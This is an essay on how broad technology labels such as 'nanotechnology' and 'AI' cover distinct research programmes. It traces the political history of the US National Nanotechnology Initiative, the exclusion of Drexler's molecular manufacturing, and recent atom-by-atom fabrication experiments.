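# When one label covers several technologies: nanotechnology, AI and the case for more specific terms

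## What it means for one label to cover several programmes

Some names for technologies, such as "nanotechnology" and "artificial intelligence", cover several quite different lines of research. Around 2003, shops were selling trousers with a stain-resistant chemical treatment that an American company, Nano-Tex, licensed to clothing makers and described as nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler had been using the same word since 1986 for machines of molecular size that would build products with atomic precision. He later proposed a factory full of such machines, which would be able to assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Nobody has built such a factory, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could.

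Respected sources support both uses of the word. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates US government research in the field, defines nanotechnology in its brochure *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026) as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The brochure lists water- and stain-resistant fabrics along with AI chips and drug delivery. Drexler has objected to this sort of list, telling a reporter that the term is "almost meaningless" if it includes waterproof coatings. *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, in The New Atlantis, reprinted the remark.

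The fabric's makers also argued over the word. In a newspaper report excerpted in Nanobot's *Is nano business nanotechnology?* (2003), Robert Morris, an IBM research director, called the treatment "really just better chemistry". Its inventor, David Soane, replied that he had designed the chemicals to assemble themselves into precise molecular structures. Nano-Tex later made an argument like Morris's against other firms, when its head of research complained to Textile World that some products on the market were not really nanotechnology by the NNI's definition. Such disputes can go on indefinitely, and it is more useful to ask what someone who knows about the fabric can justifiably conclude about the factory.

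### Four tests

Call a line of research a programme if it has its own goal, methods, evidence of feasibility and expected consequences. Four questions then help to tell two programmes apart:

- Goal: what would the researchers count as success?
- Method: by what means do they hope to get there?
- Evidence of feasibility: what has anyone built, measured or calculated that bears on whether it can work?
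- Consequences: what would change in the world if it succeeded?

Two programmes differ on a test to the extent that the answer for one leaves the answer for the other open.

The fabric and the factory differ on all four. Nano-Tex wanted cloth that sheds coffee and still feels like cloth. Drexler wanted a general means of making large objects from data files, which he and others now call atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The methods differ too, because the fabric chemicals arrange themselves, whereas the factory's machines would put reactive molecules in place under programmed control. There is still a faint resemblance. Nano-Tex's marketing head told Specialty Fabrics Review that nanotechnology requires "ordered assembly" of particles, and an APM factory would also assemble things in order.

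There is far more evidence for the fabric treatment than for atomically precise manufacturing (APM). About 50 apparel companies had licensed the treatment within a couple of years. The evidence for APM consists of theoretical calculations, and when Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, looked into the subject, it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The treatment means less laundry, while Open Philanthropy thought that APM would probably make computing, materials and medicine radically cheaper and better, and would also let people produce new weapons quickly and in quantity from a very small industrial base.

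Other pairs are harder to separate. In DNA origami, DNA assembles itself in solution into a designed three-dimensional shape. Open Philanthropy classes it as nanotechnology but not as APM, because it offers no programmable way to manufacture large objects. The two differ greatly in their consequences and in the present evidence for them, since DNA nanotechnology is an active laboratory field. But both aim at structures designed at the molecular level, and their methods may turn out to be connected, because Drexler's preferred route to APM starts from self-assembling biomolecules of this kind. A success in DNA origami is therefore some evidence about APM, unlike a better stain-repellent finish, but researchers dispute how much. The physicist Richard Jones thinks the biomolecular route is the more promising one but doubts that it leads from soft machines to the hard ones Drexler has in mind.

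Drexler's own two proposals have similar ambitions but different methods. His 1986 book described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would build almost anything, an idea usually called molecular nanotechnology. APM would put the machinery in a factory, and Drexler doesn't claim that it could build almost anything. People have argued that either could lead to a global catastrophe, but the evidence for the two differs, and Drexler regards his analysis of the assemblers as the more uncertain. Open Philanthropy noted that the Royal Society's dismissal of "molecular manufacturing" seemed to be aimed at ideas from molecular nanotechnology, and found it unclear whether the criticism also applied to APM.

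It is often better to ask which tests the programmes differ on, and whether the argument at hand depends on one of those tests, than to ask whether they are the same technology.

### Umbrella terms, jingle and jangle

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call words like "nanotechnology" umbrella terms. An umbrella term links several areas of research to one another and to a promise about what they will do for society. An ordinary collective noun such as "furniture" also covers many things, but no one uses it to seek public funding for a promised benefit. Drexler (2004), whose work predated the broad definition of nanotechnology, complained in *Nanotechnology* that this definition had let specialists in unrelated fields borrow the mystique of his subject. Rip and Voß also note that the European Commission and the British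 research councils have started using the plural, "nanotechnologies".

Conflation is the mistake of treating evidence or claims about one programme as if they held for another with the same label. A later piece in The New Atlantis complained that the press regularly did this with the two nanotechnologies.

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed out that "college student" covers part-time and full-time students, extension students and residents, new arrivals and graduates. Because the words sound the same each time, people come to treat these groups as one. Thorndike quoted a Professor Aikins, who called this the "jingle" fallacy. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, retold the example and added the converse, the "jangle" fallacy, in which people believe there are two different things because there are two different words.

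Kelley's example was school testing, where teachers spoke of "achievement" and "intelligence" as separate qualities. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of what the two kinds of test measured was the same, and he thought it absurd to classify a whole school grade by the gap between the two scores. But he accepted that there was "a modicum of difference", and that anyone studying only that difference could properly distinguish the two.

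Both errors waste effort. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block's view that jingle suggests agreements that do not exist, while jangle produces useless redundancies as researchers reinvent old ideas under new names. In nanotechnology, it is a jingle error to take the fabric as a sign of progress on the factory. Counting "APM" and "molecular manufacturing" as two research areas is a jangle error, since the terms are roughly equivalent. Anyone who proposes new terms to prevent jingle should take care not to create jangle.

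### The faulty argument and its mirror

The most tempting piece of conflation has two premises:

1. Nanotechnology is already working.
2. Nanotechnology would transform the economy.
3. So the transformation is under way.

Each premise has a reading on which it is true, or at least easy to defend. Nanoscale technology, meaning anything with important features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, is working in sunscreens and computer chips as well as trousers. And plenty of people believe premise 2 about Drexler's machines. The contributor to Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* thought that nothing had more potential to change everything than "good old-fashioned nanotechnology", and took care to add that the word no longer meant what it had meant in the 1980s. With the specific names put in, the premises become:

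1. Nanoscale technology is already working.
2. APM would transform the economy if someone built it.

It doesn't follow from these premises that a transformation is under way, because neither premise includes the claim that anyone is building APM. Keeping to one meaning doesn't make the argument work either. If "nanotechnology" means APM throughout, premise 1 is false. If it means nanoscale technology, premise 2 needs a new defence that shows how coatings and chips would transform an economy. Logicians call this switch between meanings equivocation. Morris had spotted it in the case of the trousers, which he said did not mean that nanocomputers were "just around the corner".

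Drexler (2003) explained in *From Nanotech to Zettatech* that his original vision gave the word "nanotechnology" its reputation for enormous promise and danger, while research at the time gave it a reputation as "something happening right now". People who hear one word naturally combine the two reputations.

A defender could try to repair the argument by adding the premise that today's nanoscale work leads to APM. That claim deserves to be taken seriously for some of the work, and Drexler held that some researchers were already developing the necessary capabilities, largely without intending to. But the argument would then rest on DNA origami and related work, the trousers would no longer count as evidence, and the conclusion would be weaker, something like "some early steps may be under way".

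In 2004 The New Atlantis argued that Congress had fallen for Drexler's original vision of nanotechnology and was paying for it. A new law had put federal spending on nanotechnology on course to pass $1 billion a year by 2008, though the products on sale were modest. The journal's best evidence was a House floor speech in which Congressman Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". One or two speeches are weak evidence of why Congress passed the law, and a member could have voted for it in the hope of better semiconductors.

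The drafting of the law shows more clearly how much two similar phrases can differ in meaning. An earlier version called for a study of the technical merits of "molecular manufacturing". The final version instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. A finding that it was feasible would have left molecular manufacturing as uncertain as before.

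The mirror argument runs the other way:

1. Nanotechnology is a fantasy.
2. So nanotechnology raises no serious questions.

Here the premise is about molecular manufacturing, but the conclusion covers everything called nanotechnology. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's main US lobbying group, asserted the premise when he called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief". If he was right, which the evidence doesn't establish, nobody need worry about "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the earth's resources. But that wouldn't show that the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. In 2003 Vicki Colvin of Rice University told Congress that researchers should test the safety of nanoparticles at once. Her centre had surveyed a field with more than 12,000 citations a year and found no documented research on the risks.

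The Wyss Institute at Harvard reports that water-resistant textile coatings account for half of the world's use of PFAS, a family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that pose risks to reproductive and immune health. Chemical analysis can determine whether a given "nano" stain-repellent finish contains PFAS, and the answer does not depend on whether assemblers are feasible.

In July 2003 Modzelewski's own organisation announced that it would study the health and environmental safety of nanoparticles. A person can think molecular manufacturing is nonsense and also want the nanoparticles in sunscreen tested for safety.

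Drexler saw one advantage in the broad usage, since sweeping fears of nanotechnology become absurd once the term includes computer chips. He is right about a fear of everything small, but this doesn't address the worry about cheap weapons from molecular factories. Drexler called the two dangers "false fears (and false denials of fears)".

### When breadth does no harm

Broad terms are mostly useful. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Applications of Nanotechnology* lists stain-resistant fabrics on the same web page as transistors and cancer treatments, and a reader can correctly gather from it that all of them depend on structure at very small scales. For many purposes the label hardly matters. According to the newspaper report on Nano-Tex, whether the treatment was "true" nanotechnology was irrelevant from a business standpoint, and it presumably doesn't matter to people buying trousers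 either.

A broad label causes confusion when people lack narrower words or forget to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, imagine a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side is talking about bikes and the other about trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, the media announce that vehicles have become faster, and customers call dealers to ask when new models will arrive. A passage quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* concludes that almost any statement about "vehicles" in such a world will be true of only a small fraction of them.

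Real English also has the word "vehicle", and it does no harm because speakers switch to "bike" or "truck" as soon as the difference matters. A broad label does harm only when someone applies a conclusion about one programme to another that differs on the point in question. It is safe to infer that a vehicle can get a person from one place to another. The customers who rang their dealers went wrong because their inference was about speed, and rockets and cars differ in speed.

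Very different meanings can safely share a word for another reason. When the blogger Dexter Johnson took up the dispute over the fabric, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, replied in a post that used his question as its title, *What Should We Call the (Nano)technology in Your Stain-resistant Pants?* The post pointed out that a physicist and a priest use "mass" in wildly different senses. Those senses are so far apart that nobody would draw conclusions about one from the other. The two meanings of "nanotechnology" are close enough in subject that a bad inference from one to the other can sound like a good one.

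Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI" an umbrella term for loosely related technologies. ChatGPT, for example, has little in common with the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor regard recent progress in generative AI, which produces text and images, as genuine, but they think predictive AI, which forecasts how individual people will fare, often does not work at all. In one of their cases, a prediction system expected an 85-year-old patient to be ready to leave care in seventeen days. When the time was up, she was in severe pain and could not push a walker unaided, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Improvements in chatbots are not a reason to trust such a system, even though both are called AI.

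Bender (2026), a linguist, goes further and regards the single label as part of the marketing pitch, since it suggests that one flexible technology folds proteins, plays chess, translates and holds conversations. She says these are all separate, purpose-built systems. That is too strong for translation and conversation, because a single large language model does both, and someone who infers from its skill at one that it may be decent at the other is reasoning about one system. But its fluency is no evidence of how well a bank's software predicts who will repay a loan.

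## How a broad label forms and why it lasts

Bender complained that the label "AI" is part of a sales pitch. Rip and Voß say something similar about new umbrella terms, each of which starts out as a "sales proposal" from scientists to the people who fund them. But they add that the funders are looking for proposals too. A research ministry has to justify its budget and would like to spend it on something interesting and useful. A term that suits both scientists and funders can last for decades, even if nobody can say exactly what it covers.

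### From promise to institution

The process begins when scientists seek money for a new line of research and make promises about what it will achieve. They adjust their proposals, especially the wording, to fit the political agenda. Scientists were already making such promises in the 1910s and 1920s, when advocates of colloid science presented it as the key to the nature of living matter. Their audience was mostly other scientists, but Rip and Voß think this has changed. Funders now expect much basic research to help with a recognised practical problem, so scientists must also persuade policymakers, companies and campaign groups.

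Policymakers look for promising fields that they can connect with a public interest, and occasionally they help to start one. A word that a chemist can put in a grant application and a minister can put in a speech suits everyone. At first such a word is only a fragile proposal. It gains force when supply and demand "clinch", meaning that scientists and funders settle on the same word for what scientists offer and funders pay for. Sometimes this happens at a single, very visible event.

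Governments then set up programmes and coordinating offices under the label, universities open centres and train students, and publishers start journals. Once people's jobs and budgets depend on the label, they either cannot stop using it or would lose something by doing so.

Rip and Voß admit that nobody can tell at the time whether an event has secured a label's place, so their account is better at explaining a history than at predicting one. Support from scientists and funders also doesn't guarantee that one label will prevail. In their other case, research on sustainability, there were plenty of eager scientists and interested funders, but "sustainability science", "global change research" and "earth system science" went on competing. A global programme launched in 2012 tried to combine several of these under the title "Future Earth – research for global sustainability". Part of the difficulty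 was that a sustainable planet benefits everyone, which makes it harder to justify paying for the research from one country's budget, whereas nanotechnology promised benefits that a country could hope to keep for itself.

### The word before the money

Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, in the proceedings of a Japanese industrial conference. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how the NNI won its funding, says that Taniguchi meant the machining of devices to tolerances below a micrometre. The New Atlantis puts his target at about one nanometre. Later writers cite Taniguchi but ignore his definition, which on either account covered precision engineering and not Drexler's assemblers or fabric treatments.

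Drexler published his first paper on nanotechnology in 1981, about designing protein molecules that could lead to molecular machines. His 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, brought the idea and the word to the general public. He also presented the technology in terms that suited the political agenda. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore, just back from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, held a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler testified that molecule-by-molecule control could become the basis of cleaner, more efficient manufacturing. McCray describes this as the most visible discussion of nanotechnology in Congress up to that point.

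Meanwhile, funding agencies were using the word more loosely. Britain had a National Initiative on Nanotechnology from 1986, the year of Drexler's book, but it failed to interest industry. Switzerland started a scheme in 1994, and Germany and Sweden followed in 1996. These programmes dealt with specific topics in existing fields. Many scientists who might have used the word saw no need for it and were content to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry.

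In 1986 the word "nanotechnology" existed, but nobody was yet using it as a label for all of this research. That year Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can produce images of individual atoms on a surface. Histories of nanotechnology now list the prize as a milestone, but Rip and Voß found no mention of nanotechnology in the press release or the laureates' speech, which placed the work in surface science.

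### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Mihail Roco did the most to change this. He was a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research. According to McCray, Roco wanted to rid nanotechnology of its exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. In 1997 he and two colleagues organised a workshop to compare American research with work abroad. Federal agencies were then spending about $115 million a year on scattered nanotechnology programmes, and Roco argued that the country was falling behind. He then chaired a working group from several agencies, which met throughout 1998 and drafted the plan for the NNI.

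On 11 March 1999 Roco presented the plan, which would cost about $500 million, to two of President Clinton's advisers, Neal Lane and Thomas Kalil. By the end of the two-hour meeting, nanotechnology had beaten the competing proposals.

*The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) describes how White House officials promoted nanoscale research. They told the science agencies that if any of them asked for more money for this research than the budget office had advised, the White House would fight for the increase. With the help of researchers, they chose "grand challenges" that would be easy to explain to the public, such as storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. They also wanted to increase funding for physics, chemistry and engineering, which had lagged behind funding for biomedical research. An initiative that drew on all three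 fields would help to correct this, and a narrow term would have been much less useful for that purpose.

Scientists helped promote the label. In June 1999 Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules known as buckyballs, told a House committee that someone should be bold enough to "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. He said the money would go to individual researchers across the country rather than to one or two giant laboratories.

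Clinton announced the NNI at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 21 January 2000, which Rip and Voß treat as the clinching event. Congress then provided $465 million for the first year according to McCray, or $422 million according to Lane and Kalil. Both figures are more than 50% above the previous year's $270 million.

### Shelter, then pressure

Directors had already begun to put "nanotechnology" in the names of their institutes, and more did so after 2000. Scientists used the word more emphatically in grant proposals. The Institute of Physics had launched the first nanoscale journal in 1990, and the total had reached only 18 by 1998. By 2010 publishers had launched 165, of which 142 were still appearing. Some of this growth must reflect new research as well as relabelling, since journals need papers to print. Other governments compared their spending with America's and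 argued that they must not fall behind.

The label "nanotechnology" became hard for researchers to avoid. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, quotes Stan Williams, who founded a research group at Hewlett-Packard and called it "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the associations of "nanotechnology". Eventually the public used the word so widely that he and his colleagues "essentially had to adopt it". Williams was an insider in the field, and Lane and Kalil record that he co-led the January 1999 workshop that helped to draw up a detailed research agenda for it.

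In the early years, the label let scientists pursue their own interests under the new name of "nanoscientists". Rip and Voß describe the first round of funding as somewhat indiscriminate. The promise of large future benefits justified this. Clinton had said that some of the goals might take twenty years or more, so nobody could reasonably demand results within three years.

But funders who agree to wait because of a promise can later ask whether it has been kept. Major innovations were slow to arrive, and by the late 2000s politicians wanted value for money. NanoNed, a publicly funded Dutch consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010, had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15 per cent of its budget on work related to possible risks.

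A label often survives disappointment, and Rip and Voß cite a study by Kornelia Konrad that helps to explain why. In the 1990s governments and cities invested in projects under the name of "the information superhighway". When projects failed, officials blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects without reconsidering the promise. In nanotechnology, venture capitalists began to withdraw after the first enthusiasm, and advocates started to talk about "green nanotechnology". A broad label makes this easy because, when one programme disappoints, advocates can nearly always point to another. The institutes and journals will also remain even if the word goes out of fashion.

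### Who may use the word

Once a word brings in money, people care who else is using it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for efforts by scientists and their allies to settle what counts as legitimate science. McCray regards the treatment of Drexler as a classic example.

Criticism of Drexler and his followers began before there was much money to protect. In 1991 a critic told the journal *Science* that Drexler's following might as well be called "nanoreligion". A few years later the chemist David Jones, reviewing a book about Drexler, wrote that nanotechnology belonged in the "freak-show" of over-optimistic forecasting until someone answered the scientific questions about it. Other critics complained that the enthusiasts were using up credibility that laboratory scientists had earned.

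After 2000 the same scorn had practical consequences. Rip and Voß say that the label became institutional almost overnight, so those now responsible for it had to decide what it covered, and calling molecular manufacturing "science fiction" became common. In *Small, but Determined*, Mody (2004) describes Drexler's "ritual expulsion" by ordinary as well as prominent researchers. Smalley led the public argument against Drexler, and the two published a bitter exchange in 2003.

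The clearest case of exclusion is the removal of the molecular manufacturing study from the 2003 law. Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, whose president, Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had been at work. But The New Atlantis reported that another Alliance official had already admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. This shows that the industry's lobbyists were trying to exclude Drexler's programme, even from a study that might have refuted it. It doesn't prove that they caused the removal, since the staff may have had their own reasons.

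Drexler did boundary work too. Mody notes that Drexler tried hard to restrict "nanotechnology" to the precise positioning of individual atoms, while his opponents were happy to extend it back to medieval glassmakers, whose stained glass got some of its colour from tiny particles of gold. Drexler also called the mainstream work superficial nanotechnology, as opposed to deep nanotechnology. Rip and Voß judge that he lost this contest.

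Almost all chemists work with things of nanometre size, so the programme needed a further limit. Lane and Kalil insist that the NNI was never meant to pay for all research at that scale. It was supposed to emphasise new properties and functions that depend on small size, and the ability to control matter at that scale. The programme was therefore narrower on paper than the "any technology with nanoscale features" that Drexler complained about. But this was more an emphasis than a rule, and chemists applying for grants could probably identify a new property in their work to satisfy it.

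### Was it a takeover?

Drexler and his allies say that others took over the term "nanotechnology" and cut out its original meaning. Their history starts with the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined arranging atoms one by one, and a billion tiny factories working at once, in a December 1959 lecture at Caltech called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". In Drexler's 2004 account, this "Feynman vision" of machines that build with atom-by-atom control made nanotechnology a buzzword and launched a worldwide race. Specialists in other fields then formed a coalition to seek funding under a broader definition. He says the coalition's leaders later feared that public worry about the dangers would threaten their funding, so they narrowed the definition to exclude the Feynman vision.

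Adam Keiper, who wrote the 2004 New Atlantis piece about Congress and Drexler's vision, takes the same side. Around the lecture's fiftieth anniversary, he wrote in a post for the magazine that none of the federal research money had yet gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubts that soft biological machines will lead to hard ones, rejects the story in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He calls it misleading "at almost every point". He says Feynman's lecture was an imaginative collection of ideas about control on a small scale, rather than a single vision. Several of these ideas were achieved without assemblers. Very small writing underlies modern information technology, and materials built up in layers of atomic precision are used in white LEDs and DVD players. Jones finds only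 two ideas in the lecture that fed into Drexler's programme: tiny factories, and doing chemistry by physically moving things into place. He also thinks the story gives Drexler too little credit, because Drexler's early arguments relied heavily on the protein machinery of living cells, which Feynman had barely mentioned.

Toumey had already checked how much the lecture influenced anyone. He picked three developments that most people would regard as crucial to nanotechnology: the scanning tunnelling microscope, the related atomic force microscope, and Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer's use of a scanning tunnelling microscope to move 35 xenon atoms into place. All three dated from 1990 or earlier. He found three citations of the lecture in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s, and the yearly count did not reach ten until 1992.

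He then wrote to the scientists. Rohrer replied that the lecture had influenced the microscope "not whatsoever", and Binnig had never read it. Eigler had read it years earlier and went back to it within weeks of first moving atoms, but said it had not affected the technical side of his work. Four other leading researchers also denied any direct influence. One of them, the chemist George Whitesides, suspected that most people had become excited about the field for their own reasons and then "leaned on Feynman" to justify their interest.

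Eight replies is a small sample, and citations don't record what people pass on in conversation. The lecture did influence some researchers. Michael Roukes of Caltech wrote that it had profoundly inspired two decades of his research, and in 1985 two Stanford researchers claimed a $1,000 prize that Feynman had offered in it, by writing the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at 1/25,000 of its normal size. Still, Toumey gives good reasons to reject the idea that nanotechnology grew out of the lecture. Drexler found it only while looking up references for his 1981 paper, when his own ideas were already taking shape. Calling his programme "the Feynman vision" linked it to a distinguished physicist after the fact, as Clinton, Lane and Kalil did with theirs.

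There turned out to be little dispute about Drexler's originality. In a reply to Jones in the comments at The New Atlantis, Keiper said he would still quibble about the NNI but agreed that too much emphasis on Feynman can be unfair to Drexler.

Some evidence supports the claim that Drexler's vision secured the NNI's funding. McCray concludes that mainstream science managers "embraced and repackaged" the most extreme scenarios. In 1998, Lane told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings. But Clinton's examples in 2000 were stronger materials, denser data storage and earlier detection of tumours, and none of these obviously needs an assembler. Legislators also had more ordinary motives. Many worried about competition from Japan and Europe, and Senator Trent Lott wanted research facilities in places such as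 Mississippi, his home state. Keiper quoted speeches as evidence of what Congress believed, but they date from November 2003, three years after Congress first funded the NNI.

Drexler was more modest in a 2005 email to Toumey, writing that he would never suggest his studies had inspired the bulk of what people now called nanotechnology. He said that work continued older research in chemistry, materials science and microscopy under a new name, and had inherited some of the excitement about his own subject. His account fits the record much better than the story that a vision started a race.

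"Takeover" is also too strong a term for what happened to the word, because Drexler's meaning was for a time the most famous but never the only one. Taniguchi used the word first, and a British government programme was using it in the year *Engines of Creation* came out. Even Keiper's point about the money depends on what counts as part of Drexler's programme. Jones is certain that the NNI funded some research on using scanning tunnelling microscopes to carry out chemical reactions. That is close to one of the two ideas he thinks Drexler shared with Feynman, though still far from a factory.

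Jones's last objection is that the quarrel is parochial. He estimates that the United States does between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology, and says researchers in China, Korea and Japan simply get on with their work. That is a fair warning against explaining a worldwide field by what happened in Congress. But Rip and Voß found that funding agencies everywhere used the NNI as their reference point, so an American decision about what the word covered had effects well beyond America.

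The exclusion itself is the best-supported part of Drexler's story, and Jones does not argue against it. The motives behind it are less well supported. The Foresight Institute says Smalley attacked molecular manufacturing because he feared for government funding. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned of grey goo in the magazine *Wired*, and the NNI's supporters could easily imagine a public backlash. McCray agrees that they saw this danger, though he found no direct evidence that Joy's article affected the debate in Congress that summer.

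Williams told Toumey that his biggest obstacle in presenting his work to the public was the hype and anxiety Drexler had caused. Eigler said every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best". A researcher could easily have believed both that Drexler was mistaken and that he was bad for funding, and either belief would have been reason enough to avoid being associated with him.

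## The programmes called nanotechnology

Drexler's definition of nanotechnology lost out to one based mostly on size. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists three parts of that definition: work at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, structures whose small size gives them new properties, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. The NNI later shortened this to the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications".

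The Foresight Institute's *A better nanotechnology definition* complained that the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) had given up trying to improve on "anything 1-100 nm". That is a little unfair, since the NNI's *About Nanotechnology* still says the field is "not simply working at ever-smaller dimensions". But the NNI's new wording drops atomic-scale control, the part closest to Drexler's programme, and does not specify what researchers are trying to make or how. The National Academies noted in their 2025 review of the NNI that the focus on physical scale makes nanotechnology relevant to many disciplines.

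The size of a device's parts used to be a better guide to how they were made. Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his 1986 book, contrasts molecular technology with "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups and progressed from flint chips to silicon chips. In 1986, the parts of microcircuits were measured in micrometres. Molecules are about a thousand times smaller, so Drexler could use "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably. Chipmakers have since shrunk their parts to nanometres while still using bulk methods.

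At least six programmes use the name "nanotechnology" or have used it: nanoscale materials and coatings, nanoscale electronics, moving single atoms with microscopes, DNA nanotechnology and other self-assembly, Drexler's molecular nanotechnology, and atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

### Materials and coatings

Some materials behave differently when their grains or layers are small enough, partly because far more of their atoms lie on the surface, where they can react. A cube one centimetre across has six square centimetres of surface. Cutting it into cubes ten nanometres across increases the total surface to about 600 square metres. Small particles can also differ from larger pieces in colour, strength and magnetism. Manufacturers get these effects with bulk methods such as mixing, heating and spraying, without choosing where individual atoms go.

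Products already on sale are evidence that nanoscale materials research works. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) requests $1.45 billion for NNI research of all kinds. Its current examples of applications are smart windows with nanoscale coatings, materials for purifying water, and light, heat-resistant materials for aerospace. When such research succeeds, it improves products people already buy and creates new particles that regulators have to check.

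Regulators need a more precise definition than funders do. Nanowerk's *What Is Nanotechnology?* summarises the European Commission's 2022 recommendation, under which a material generally counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. A powder in which half the grains are 50 nanometres across and half are 500 would therefore qualify, even though the small grains make up only about a thousandth of its mass. The definition also covers natural particles, which no one made for a technological purpose.

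Some of this programme is also older than its name. In *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* (2005), the physicist Philip Moriarty described a "dramatic international rebranding" of research on solids and surfaces. Surface scientists used to call the patterns that atoms form at a surface "surface reconstructions", but twenty years later they called them nanowires, nanorods and nanodots. He thought the same had happened in colloid science and thin-film growth. Anyone who judges the pace of "nanotechnology" by the success of nanomaterials is therefore counting decades of work that came before the label.

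### Electronics

Chipmakers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, wash away part of the film, then etch or add material where the wafer is bare. They repeat this layer by layer, forming billions of transistors together. The pattern sets the edges of each region but not the positions of the atoms inside it.

The semiconductor industry is already enormous, and the 2026 budget supplement notes that its technologies "have long been at the nanoscale". Researchers now want new materials and layouts that will let computers, including those used for AI, do more with less power. This goal differs from that of the window coating, but chips depend on advances in materials, and the two programmes overlap.

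The manufacturing method also affects what goes into a chip. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler pointed out that Intel's latest processor used about a third of all non-radioactive elements. Many were there to suit the manufacturing process, for example as barriers to stop neighbouring materials from mixing at high temperatures. He thought a factory that placed atoms precisely could make comparable but smaller devices from far fewer elements. The electronics industry also aims to make smaller devices, but its method is entirely different, so its success is no evidence that Drexler's method would work.

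### Moving atoms one at a time

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a very sharp tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls so steeply as the gap widens that a computer can map individual atoms from it. The tip can also move atoms, as Eigler and Schweizer showed with xenon.

A more practical technique starts with silicon covered in hydrogen. Electrons from the tip knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and researchers then add a substance whose molecules react only at the bare spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) calls this an important approach for making atomic-scale devices, but notes that precise placement has worked for only a few elements and molecules, including phosphorus and arsenic.

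The same paper reports on a new arrangement, which CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since developed further. Its researchers scatter tall molecules on a flat piece of silicon. Each molecule has three legs and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. A silicon chip with a flat end hangs above them. In an ordinary microscope a sharp tip scans a flat surface, but here the sharp molecules on the surface produce an image of the flat chip, which is where the building takes place.

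To build something, the researchers use a voltage to remove the iodine, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. They switch the voltage off and bring the chip towards the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms. As they pull back, a bond has to break. If it is the one between the carbon pair and its molecule, the pair stays on the chip, and they move on to a fresh molecule.

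In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method on hydrogen-covered silicon, after removing two hydrogen atoms at each chosen spot. They placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Building on top of earlier work is an advance because most previous structures made with probe microscopes had spread along the surface.

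Results depended heavily on preparation. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then designed a molecule to remove silicon atoms, mainly by substituting carbon, which forms a stronger bond, for the germanium atom that held the carbon pair. The new molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 K (about −196 °C), and the team used it to cut out a pattern of about ten atoms.

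Both teams come from CBN, and Future Timeline (2026) reported in June that the first of these papers had not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers identify their products partly by comparing microscope images with simulations, but Cowie and colleagues support the match with several other kinds of evidence, including that images made with a molecule look different after it has lost its carbon.

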